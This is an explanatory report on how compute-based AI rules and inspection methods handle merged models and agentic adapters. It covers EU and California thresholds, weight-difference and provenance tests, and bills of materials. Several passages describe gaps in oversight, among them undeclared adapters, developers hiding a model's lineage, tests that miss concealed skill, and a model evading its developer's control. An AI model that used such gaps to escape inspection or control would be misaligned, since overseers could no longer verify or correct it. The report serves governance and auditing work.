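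The training settings offer a separate check. The run had 300 steps, each with 128 tasks and 16 attempts per task, for a total of 614,400 attempts. Prompts could have up to 5,120 tokens and responses up to 16,384. If every attempt had reached both limits, the model would have processed about 13 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to learn from it. This gives

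8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

The rule ignores some of the extra work that long texts require, but the result supports an estimate of around 10²¹ or less.

The computing needed for training rises roughly in proportion to the number of base model weights that process each token. With a trillion weights instead of 8 billion, the same training would take 125 times as much computing, or about 1.8 × 10²³ operations using the higher estimate. That is 56 times less than 10²⁵. If the attempts were also ten times as long, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁴, and ten times as many training steps as well would bring it above 10²⁵. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce these figures.

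A small agentic adapter takes very little compute to train, but a long run on a frontier-sized base might not. The amount of training needed to make such a model a capable agent matters as much as the size of the base, and Wu and colleagues' workplace tasks provide little evidence of how much training that takes.

Merging requires no training steps and uses almost no compute in either case. Computing the update from a rank-32 adapter takes about 64 operations per weight, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for a model with 8 billion weights. A modern chip can do that in a small fraction of a second, although loading and saving the files takes longer.

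### Could the developer declare run B too?

Run B is itself a training run, so the developer could declare it. If the rule covered every run, an inspector would have B's data, reward and compute. A rule that covered only runs above 10²⁵ operations would leave B out unless B counted toward a larger total.

Shavit's scheme falls somewhere in between. It requires a transcript for every run on a chip that inspectors select, although it doesn't aim to catch fine-tuning. Without a transcript, inspectors couldn't tell whether the weights in a snapshot came from a large run or a small one. Developers don't know in advance which chips will be selected, so a developer who trained B on monitored chips would have to keep B's transcript.

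Inspectors would rarely ask for it, though. Run B takes about 42 chip-days, so at one snapshot per chip every ten days, about four chips would hold evidence of it. If the company has 100,000 chips and inspectors check 63 a month, enough to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations, the chance that they pick one of those four in a given month is about

63 × 4 / 100,000 ≈ 0.25%,

or one in 400. The scheme also leaves out consumer chips, and Shavit would like to exempt some data-centre chips for education and small-scale research.

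Another difficulty is that B starts from A's finished weights, while Shavit and Choi et al. both want each run to start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce from a seed. Shavit wants this because a developer could otherwise report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. If the rule treats B as a continuation of A, the developer has to extend A's declaration to include B. If the rule treats the base as fixed and covers only the adapter's new weights, B can have its own declaration and A's can stay unchanged.

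Jia and colleagues handle this with what they call a chain of trust. A run that starts from trained weights must come with a proof for those weights, which may in turn depend on an earlier proof. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for its parts, so five proofs that each pass 99% of the time would all pass about 95% of the time. In the fictional case, B's proof would refer back to A's. The developer finished A's proof before B began, so it can't refer to B, and an inspector who starts with the declared base has no link to follow.

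The chain doesn't cover step C either, because a merge has no training steps to repeat. Yet C would be the easiest part of the history to verify. An inspector with A's weights and B's adapter could repeat the addition and check whether the result matches D, allowing for rounding. The inspector would only need to know which two files to add, and a lineage record would identify them.

Declaring B is also easier than proving the declaration. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. They compute the seed from the complete dataset before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model creates much of its data during training. Shavit raises the same problem for his proposal that developers commit to their data in advance. These methods would better suit an adapter trained on a fixed set of demonstrations. A log like Liu and Sharma's, which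 records each batch as training uses it, could in principle include an agent's attempts and rewards, but an inspector would still need evidence that these were genuine. A rule about agentic AI would depend on the kind of training that current transcript checks handle least well.

The base model's developer may know nothing about the adapter. If the base model's weights are public, a second company can train the adapter and a third can merge the two. The base model's developer then has nothing to declare beyond its own training run. The company that does the merge must have both the base model and the adapter, so it is in the best position to report that the merged model came from them.

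## How do laws and treaty proposals count combined models?

European Union guidelines add up the computing used to produce merged weights, and California's main law on frontier AI counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a small adapter run adds so little to a large base model's total that it rarely changes the model's legal status. Another company that adds the adapter will usually not have the EU duties that apply to model providers.

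Suppose a developer trains a base model with a trillion weights, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, above both the EU and California thresholds. The developer then trains an agentic adapter by reinforcement learning and merges it into the base. At the higher estimate given earlier for a base of this size, the adapter run takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 0.09% of the base's total.

How a rule treats this merge depends on whether it regulates a training run, a model or a whole system, and on whether it adds up the compute used to train each separate part. The treatment also depends on whom the rule holds responsible for a modified model and which changes require a new filing.

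### One model for its whole life

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and for the AI systems that companies build from them. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, the act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

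The EU amended the act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most important change postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows no change to the 10²⁵ threshold or the two-week deadline.

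The act doesn't define where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that merging, among other techniques, makes this hard to decide. They therefore define a model broadly. Any development by its provider from the start of the large pre-training run onward counts as part of the same model, even after release. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

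In the example, the merged model is therefore legally the same model as the base. The developer has already notified the Commission about the base, so the merge doesn't normally require a second notice. The developer must still keep assessing the model's risks and update its technical documentation. That documentation must cover the training methods, data and computing, as well as what the model "is designed to optimise for". This last item should include the adapter's reward.

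The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, so it could find out about the agentic training that way, but not from the compute figure in the notice. Providers report that figure to two significant digits, so it would be 2.0 × 10²⁶ with or without the adapter. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, which in this case is more than 300 times the compute used to train the adapter.

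The definition is harder to apply when a skill comes from a model with a different pre-training run. The guidelines don't explain whether the combined model is part of the lifecycle of one parent model, both or neither.

### Which computing counts?

As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then deal with particular cases:

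| Use of computing | Should the provider count it towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Training weights that the provider later merges or averages into the model | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the provider uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
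| Training a parent model used in distillation | Not required |
| Training a reward model | Not required |
| Evaluating the model without improving it | Not required |

The rule on merged weights matters because merging itself takes almost no computing. The provider has to report the computing used to train the adapter as well as the computing used to merge it.

Distillation is counted differently from merging, so two models with similar skills can have different official compute totals. A provider that merged Wu and colleagues' five 8-billion-weight experts would count the 4,670 GPU-hours spent training them, while one that distilled them could count only the 899 GPU-hours of the distillation step.

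The guidelines' merging rule also doesn't specify whether the training of a shared base counts once or once for each model merged. Suppose a provider merges three experts that all started from the same base, which took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The total is a little over 4 × 10²⁴ if the base's training counts once, but at least 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, if it counts once for each expert. Counting it once makes more sense, since the training happened only once.

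Task vectors raise a similar question. Lin and colleagues moved instruction-following skill from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 by adding the difference between Llama 3.0's fine-tuned and pre-trained weights. Read literally, the guidelines could require the developer to count all of Llama 3.0's pre-training. A narrower reading would count only the fine-tuning, because the subtraction removes the pre-trained weights from what the developer adds.

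The guidelines are less specific about parts a developer attaches at run time. The general rule would cover a separate adapter if the adapter is legally part of the model. The Commission excludes "auxiliary models" from the count, but its examples are models that help with training, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply to a planner that directs the finished model. The planner might instead count as a separate model within a larger AI system.

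If so, the base model's total wouldn't change, and the rules for AI systems would apply to the combination. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for overseeing such a system when the same provider makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. One authority would then be responsible for both the system and the model.

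When training compute is added together, an adapter run of 1.8 × 10²³ operations could push a base model over the 10²⁵ threshold only if the base's own total was already within about 2% of it. Providers of models below the threshold must track compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if later training takes the total over it. A long agentic training run, or a merge with another large model, is more likely to do so than a small adapter.

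### When another company adds the adapter

Under the EU rules, a second company that trains the adapter and merges it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

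In the example, a third of the base's compute is 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 370 times the adapter run. If the second company can't find out or estimate the base's compute, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is still 18 times the adapter run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

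The Commission made the limit relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It accepts that few current modifications reach the limit of one third, but expects the limit to matter more in the future.

But compute may be a poor guide to how much an adapter changes what a model can do, as Zhou and colleagues' large gains on simulated app tasks suggest. The Commission calls the one-third test only an indicator and wants each case assessed individually, which leaves some room to act on a small modification with a large effect. Still, a company that relies on the indicator would normally conclude that it isn't a provider.

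In that case, the second company wouldn't have to document the agentic training under the rules for general-purpose models. The original provider might not know about the training at all. The second company could still have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the system does.

If the second company does become a provider, its documentation only has to cover the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) also notes. It can add a description of the changes and the new training data to the original provider's documentation. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the second company must notify the Commission.

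The one-third test is difficult to apply when a company merges two models that other developers trained separately. Suppose each model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If training the second model counts as part of modifying the first, the modification used as much computing as the first model's training, well over the one-third threshold. If only the merging company's own computing counts, the modification used almost none. The guidelines also don't explain which of the two is the original model.

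It can be unclear who modified a model. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. According to the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If this makes the host responsible, a customer's agentic adapter could count as part of the original model's lifecycle, and the host would have to include it in the model's documentation.

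### California's cumulative count

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also regulates general models trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

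In the example, the developer would have to count the adapter's reinforcement learning. The total would still round to 2.0 × 10²⁶, and the model was already above the 10²⁶ threshold. Adding this adapter would change a model's status only if its earlier total was within about 0.2% of the threshold.

The definition is less clear about how to count a skill that a developer trained into one model with reinforcement learning and then transferred to another. Adding the task vector may be a "material modification" of the model that receives it, but the addition takes almost no computing. The definition doesn't specify whether the earlier training counts, whereas the EU guidelines explicitly include the training behind merged weights. A developer could also argue that an adapter kept in a separate file never modifies the base model.

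SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. The developer in the example clearly qualifies. A company that merged its own small adapter into someone else's base model probably wouldn't, even though the combined model's total training compute is above 10²⁶ operations. The law could cover a model without covering the company that gave it its agentic skill.

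Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the law requires developers to publish a report before they make a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, available to third parties. The merged model would therefore need a report if the modification is substantial. A 0.09% change in compute suggests that it isn't, but a large improvement in the model's ability to act on its own suggests that it is. The law has no numerical test like the EU's one-third rule for downstream companies.

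The legislative digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes a separate state law that already requires developers to publish documentation about training data when they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. This law has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a company that releases a modified model after a fairly small training run. But because the documentation covers data, it might describe the workplace tasks used to train an adapter without mentioning that the developer rewarded the model for completing them.

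The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 counted distillation another way. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, a much lower limit than for other models. New York has since amended the act, so this clause shows how a legislature could treat distillation but may not reflect what the final law requires.

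Small wording differences can matter a great deal in state legislation of this kind, including Illinois' SB 315. A definition that counts later fine-tuning may still exclude training done on another model. It may also count several companies' computing towards one model while making only the company that did the most training responsible for that model.

Even a clear counting rule depends on accurate figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK relied on developers' own reports. None of these jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. If a developer doesn't report an adapter's training run, a rule that adds up compute can't include it.

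### Counting operations, customers or post-training

Some proposals for international agreements would control computing more directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", a plan that combines chip registries and licences with limits on the operations a chip can perform before it stops automatically. The paper also describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the customer approaches a legal threshold.

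These proposals count the computation done by each chip or customer, rather than the computation that went into each model. In the example, the base and adapter runs would both use up part of an allowance, even if the developer never merged their results. Merging them would use almost none. If the two runs took place on different chips or in different customers' accounts, the counters alone wouldn't show that both contributed to one model. Regulators would need a separate record of the merge to calculate the model's total.

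Chip counters could still catch a training run that a developer left out of its reports. They would be most useful alongside a rule like the EU's, which defines what to add up but depends on the provider to do so honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip counting as needing more research and development, so regulators can't rely on it yet.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a draft international agreement with stricter accounting. The draft would set a separate, lower limit on post-training (further training of an existing model). An adapter run would have to meet this limit, however large the base model's training run was.

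Suppose an agreement set a separate limit on post-training, prohibiting runs of more than 10²³ operations. The adapter run for the trillion-weight model, at 1.8 × 10²³, would exceed the limit. The same training on an 8-billion-weight model would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, well within it. Such a limit would therefore control long training runs on large models better than it would control agentic skill in general. The agreement would also need a rule for adding up post-training runs whose results end up in one model.

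Aguirre's cap applies to the total operations used to train a model. The example's base model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁷ he would allow. The adapter adds almost nothing to that total, so the combined model would be far below the cap even if every training operation were counted. His proposal could still treat the combined model more strictly because of its autonomy.

### Does agentic training trigger a rule?

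Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a filing requirement specific to agentic training. Both count reinforcement learning as computing, whether it is meant to teach a model to act over many steps or improve its answers to single questions. A general limit on post-training also treats the two the same way.

The EU act gives some weight to what a model can do. The Osborne Clarke text lists a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can access among the factors that the Commission considers when deciding whether a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. An agentic adapter could therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules even if training the adapter added almost nothing to the model's total compute. But the Commission would have to notice the change and make a decision.

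The amended act also lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that describe which types of system outside assessors are qualified to examine. The code helps match assessors with high-risk systems. It doesn't require developers to declare agentic training.

The merge in the example could require a new notice to the Commission in one situation. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations may argue that the model still lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The guidelines advise it to support this argument with information about the model's training techniques and expected tool use. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A developer who had relied on the base model's limited ability to act would probably have to report the agentic adapter, however little computing it used.

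In California, agency matters more to the definition of harm than to the definition of a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the catastrophic risks covered by the law include a model committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agentic adapter could make these outcomes more likely, and so affect what a developer has to consider in assessing risk, but it wouldn't affect whether the model meets the compute threshold.

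Aguirre's tiers depend directly on a model's autonomy, however the model acquired it, and they also count autonomy that people could easily add. If a short training run for an adapter is enough to add autonomy, the base model in the example might belong in the strictest tier even before its developer trains the adapter.

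## Can inspectors see composition in the finished weights?

Inspectors can tell from finished weights that someone changed a declared base model, and they can often tell which model the finished model descends from. They can't yet tell from the weights whether the change added agentic skill. How much they can learn depends mainly on whether they have a trustworthy copy of the base.

### Subtracting the base model

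With both sets of weights, an inspector can subtract each matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the deployed model:

Δ = W_deployed − W_base.

If every entry of Δ is zero, nobody has changed this file, although the developer may still attach an adapter or side model at run time. Non-zero entries show which layers and how many weights changed. The inspector can also calculate the rank of Δ, which is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others by scaling and adding.

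In this small example, a developer folds one rank-1 adapter into a 3 by 3 matrix, then adds a second one.

| Row | Base | With one adapter | Difference from base | With two adapters | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 3) | (4, 0, 2) | (5, 2, 3) | (5, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

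With one adapter, every row of the difference is a multiple of (2, 0, 1), so the rank is 1. With two adapters, the middle row is twice the top row plus the bottom row, and the top and bottom rows aren't multiples of each other, so the rank is 2.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) give the general rule in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. A rank-r adapter changes each layer by a matrix of rank at most r, so two models with adapters of ranks r₁ and r₂ on the same base differ in each layer by a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂. If both adapters are merged into one model, the same limit applies to its difference from the base. Full fine-tuning normally leaves a difference of full rank. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter might change nearly all of the 16.8 million entries, but the difference would have a rank of at most 32 out of a possible 4,096, which would be very strong evidence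 of an adapter.

In practice, saving merged weights in a 16-bit format rounds each entry, which adds a little noise and technically makes the difference full rank. Horwitz and colleagues count only the singular values (the strengths of a matrix's separate directions) above a small threshold, which should exclude most of this noise.

The rank of the difference doesn't show how many adapters were merged. A difference of rank 32 could come from one rank-32 adapter or from two of rank 16. A full-rank difference doesn't rule out adapters, because merging methods that discard some changes, such as TIES and DARE, usually destroy the low-rank pattern.

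### Recovering the update but not the adapter

Subtraction recovers the product BA (with its scaling), but not the matrices B and A that the developer trained. In the example, the first adapter could have had B = (1, 2, 0) as a column and A = (2, 0, 1) as a row. Doubling B and halving A gives (2, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), which have exactly the same product. More generally, for any invertible r by r matrix M,

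(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA.

Infinitely many pairs of factors therefore produce the same weights and the same behaviour. An inspector can split the update into two thin matrices, but these will almost certainly contain different numbers from the developer's file and so have a different hash. This makes subtraction a poor way to trace an undeclared adapter. In the earlier fictional case, an inspector could work out what step C added to the base but could not recover the adapter file b07e. Subtraction is a good way to confirm a declared adapter, because once the developer hands over the file, the inspector can multiply its factors and compare the result with the difference in weights.

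This is harder with several adapters, because the inspector sees only the sum of their updates. The rank-2 difference in the table is the sum of two adapters' rank-1 updates, but many other pairs of rank-1 matrices have the same sum. If one adapter taught a model to summarise contracts and the other taught it to use tools, the inspector couldn't tell from the difference alone which part came from which adapter.

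### Does the difference show how the model was trained?

Reinforcement learning tends to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does, so finding that very few weights have changed would be a clue that reinforcement learning was used.

The share of changed weights wouldn't prove how a model was trained, because it varies so much, from 3.2% to 54.3% among the three agents that Yuan and colleagues merged. A cut-off high enough to include all three would also include any other model with up to 54.3% of its weights changed, and many of those might have learned by imitation.

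The count also depends on more than the training method. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so smaller updates can vanish when the developer saves the model. A short or gentle run of supervised fine-tuning could therefore look sparse.

Composition makes sparsity an even less reliable clue to how a model was trained. Reinforcement learning through a folded adapter need not leave a sparse difference, because the product BA usually changes almost every entry in a matrix, if only slightly. DARE can make the difference sparse however the expert was trained, because it can discard 90% of the expert's changes.

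Even firm evidence of reinforcement learning wouldn't establish agentic training, because developers also use reinforcement learning to improve answers to mathematics problems. Agentic training also doesn't require reinforcement learning, since Zhou and colleagues trained their AppWorld agents without it.

### Finding the parent without a trusted base

Sometimes an inspector has no base to subtract, either because the developer claims to have trained the model from scratch or because the inspector doubts that the declared base is the real one. The inspector can then compare the deployed model with possible parents.

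Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights. They rely on the order of the units in each layer, which independently trained models are unlikely to share. Their test works in four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best overall set of pairs.
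3. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree.
4. Combine the results from all the layers into one p-value, the chance of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.

Real layers have thousands of units, so the evidence can be overwhelming.

The team tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share the 7-billion-weight Llama design. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. One of these models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. A small agentic adapter changes a model much less than that, so signs of the model's ancestry should normally survive. Comparing the models' outputs worked worse. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were from each other.

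The exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the developer trained the model, and a developer trying to hide the model's origin could violate those assumptions. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which makes fewer assumptions and can compare models of different designs. It gives no exact p-value, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance would predict, while the scores for all the related pairs were close to zero. It can also locate shared parts, such as the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

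Both tests require the weights of the two models and check only where those weights came from. A student model distilled from an agent expert counts as independent of the expert if it started from different random weights, so an inspector could miss that its agentic capability came from the expert.

### Testing a model from the outside

If a company offers a model only through an online service, an inspector may not be able to get its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. The tester sends the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, to the tested model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models. The tester then measures how often the suspected parent and each control produce the same first token as the tested model.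 If the suspected parent matches the tested model significantly more often than every control does, the tester concludes that one of the two descends from the other.

Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is far too large to be chance. But something other than descent, such as similar training data, could still explain the gap.

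The researchers tested two collections totaling more than 600 models, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real. They found 89% of the real relationships in one collection and 82% in the other. With more prompts, the test found more descendants but also produced more false alarms, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models.

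The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, 55% of the reported relationships were real in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which had more varied models. Nikolić and colleagues assume the developer isn't trying to defeat the test, and they expect it to miss some heavily modified models. Their results can help an inspector decide which models to investigate, but an error rate of one in ten or twenty is high for an accusation.

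*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of independence instead, but the tester needs the suspected parent's training data. The tests also require either a large amount of text from the suspected derivative or retraining several models. The paper notes that developers may not want to disclose their data. This would be less of a problem for an authority that already held the training data for a declared base model.

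### Recovering family trees

An inspector might want to reconstruct a whole family of models rather than check one suspected parent. MoTHer, a 2024 method from Horwitz and colleagues, uses two patterns in the weights to do this. Close relatives have similar weights, so similarity shows which models are probably parent and child. The number of unusually large or small weights tends to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning, so it suggests which model came first. The method then finds the tree that best fits both patterns.

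On four sets of 105 image models, MoTHer placed between 83% and 100% of models correctly. It did best, at 100%, on models fine-tuned with adapters of varying rank, but accuracy on that set fell to 78% when the researchers used ordinary distance between weights instead of the rank of the differences. In another test, compressing half of the models lowered accuracy by less than one point, so signs of ancestry can survive routine changes that would alter every hash.

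The researchers had trained most of these models for the purpose. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that families in public repositories are messier. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, they compared MoTHer with a new method on three families from the Hugging Face repository. The figures are percentages of models whose parents each method identified correctly.

| Family | MoTHer | New method |
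|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3 | 80.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5 | 85.1 |

The new method uses both the weights and knowledge of how people publish models. For example, it assumes that a parent appears before its children, which was true of 99.73% of the documented pairs in the repository. It also assumes that nobody builds on compressed copies, which was almost always true. These assumptions are sensible for mapping a public repository, but they would help less with files from a company that has something to hide, since the company may control the dates.

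### When a model has several parents

The new method is particularly weak on merged models. It can represent a model with several parents, but it mostly doesn't identify those parents itself. Instead, it copies the list that popular merging software usually includes in the model's public description, which is the kind of record an inspector would be trying to check. The researchers say that recovering several parents from weights is largely unexplored.

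In a small early test in 2024, Horwitz and colleagues averaged three pre-trained image models in pairs, then fine-tuned five copies of each original and each merged model. By comparing the results, they identified both parents of every merged model. The cosine similarity between a merged model's weights and those of a true parent was at least 0.19, while for the unrelated model it was at most 0.001 in absolute value.

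But those parents were easy to tell apart because they had nothing in common, whereas the experts that developers merge into agents usually share a base model. If training changes an expert's weights by 1% of the length of the base's weight vector, at right angles to that vector, the cosine between expert and base is about 0.99995. By this measure, every expert looks almost identical to the base and to the other experts.

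Subtracting the base first makes the problem easier. Suppose a developer adds n experts' task vectors, all equally long and at right angles to one another. The cosine between their sum and any one of them is

cos(τ₁ + … + τₙ, τ₁) = 1/√n,

whatever the merging strength λ. With five experts, this is about 0.45. For an expert that wasn't in the merge, it should be close to zero. Wu and colleagues' five experts were nearly at right angles, so an inspector with a copy of their agent expert could probably recognise it in the merged model. If the expert is private, the inspector has nothing to compare.

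A developer can also mark a model before releasing it, by training it to give a distinctive response to certain prompts. *DNF* (2026) tests whether such marks survive merging by task arithmetic and TIES. Some kinds survived better than others, and rare or unusual trigger words made the marks more durable. A surviving mark could therefore show that an agent expert went into a merge, but only if the expert's developer had planted it beforehand. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) instead traces models' lineage from their weights, and *modelDNA* (2026) addresses the harder task of breaking a merged model down into its sources.

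### Can weights show that a model gained agentic skill?

Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest that agentic training leaves no common pattern that an inspector could find by comparing other models with one agent's task vector. Reinforcement learning updates from different domains were nearly at right angles, even with the same base model. A merged model can resemble the particular expert that went into it without showing a general sign of agency that would also identify other experts.

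The size of the weight change is no better a guide to whether a model has gained capability. Training only thirteen parameters substantially improved one model's performance in mathematics. Compressing a model changes almost all of its weights without adding any capability.

An inspector could also estimate a model's abilities from those of its relatives. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B. They had scores for only 300 of them on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five nearest relatives with known scores. The average error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. The method works because most relatives are alike, so it would tend to miss a new adapter that turned an ordinary model into a capable agent. TruthfulQA also measures single answers,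 so the result may not carry over to tasks with many steps.

The base model may already have had the skill. To show that composition added it, an inspector would need to know what the model could do before and after, which at present means running both versions on the same tasks.

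## What would a declaration have to cover to see composition?

To show that a system was composed from separate parts, a declaration would have to describe the whole deployed system and the history of each part. Five designs could supply some of this information. Lineage records, signed claims and summed compute accounts all depend on honest reporting, though the first two already exist as tools or prototypes. Hardware records could reveal a merge that nobody reported, but the hardware has only been proposed. Testing the deployed system can check for agentic skill directly, but it can miss skill that a model conceals or that a developer adds later.

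### Listing every parent

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an inventory of what went into a model, in a standard format that software can read. To work as a lineage record, it would need an entry for each parent model, adapter and merge, with the hash of each file and the method that joined them. In the earlier fictional case, the record for the merged file 91d4 would list the base 3f9c, the adapter b07e and addition as the method that combined them. The adapter's record would list the workplace tasks and the reward from run B.

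Tools can already produce these inventories in bulk. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each inventory by how many fields it can fill in, and the average score was 54 out of 100. Every inventory included the fields that identify the model, but only 39% listed any datasets and 25% any training settings. The field for the type of autonomy was always empty. The generator worked from public descriptions and files, so the field may be empty only because developers have no usual place to state how autonomous a model is.

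Information about parent models is also incomplete. According to *modelDNA*, Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model but doesn't require or check this, and more than 60% of models have no documented parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no record of how they were derived, such as by fine-tuning or merging. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. With the predictions included, the number of traceable chains of reuse rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had seemed isolated appeared as steps in longer chains. The predicted entries are still guesses, so they are better for deciding what to ask a developer than for replacing the developer's answer.

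A developer can leave a parent out of the declaration or name the wrong one. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined public adapters listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found one that mistakenly declared a different base model and another that changed the model so little that the outputs matched the base's apart from rounding. The audit checks the base model only by comparing names, so it would catch a mistake but not a deliberately false name.

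A required record would still be useful, because it turns an omission into a false statement that an authority can investigate. An inspector who has the named files can also repeat the merge. Outsiders sometimes do similar checks without legal power. *modelDNA* gives the example of Reflection-70B. Its promoters presented it in 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but other developers compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

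### Signing claims about the deployed files

A signature can tie a lineage record to particular files. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* adds a gate that checks signed claims before a company lets a model or adapter into its training or deployment systems. The gate allows the file, blocks it, or sets it aside until someone supplies the missing evidence. Besides the training details described earlier, the claims cover the file's format, any custom code inside it, and the results of security scans and basic tests. A regulator could likewise refuse deployment to any file without a signed list of its parents. The paper sets out a plan to measure how many threats the gate catches and how much delay and manual work it causes, but has no results yet.

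In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a working prototype of a related system. The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings to a separate platform, which does the training. The platform then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record itself, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. In the researchers' tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

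The prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify data or predict numbers. It also prevents developers from running their own code, which could bypass the recording. Agentic reinforcement learning would be hard to fit into such a restricted service because it needs custom environments and rewards. The record covers only the training step, and the team leaves linking records into a full lineage for future work. A more capable version could therefore record run B with the base model as an input, but would need a new type of job to record the merge in step C.

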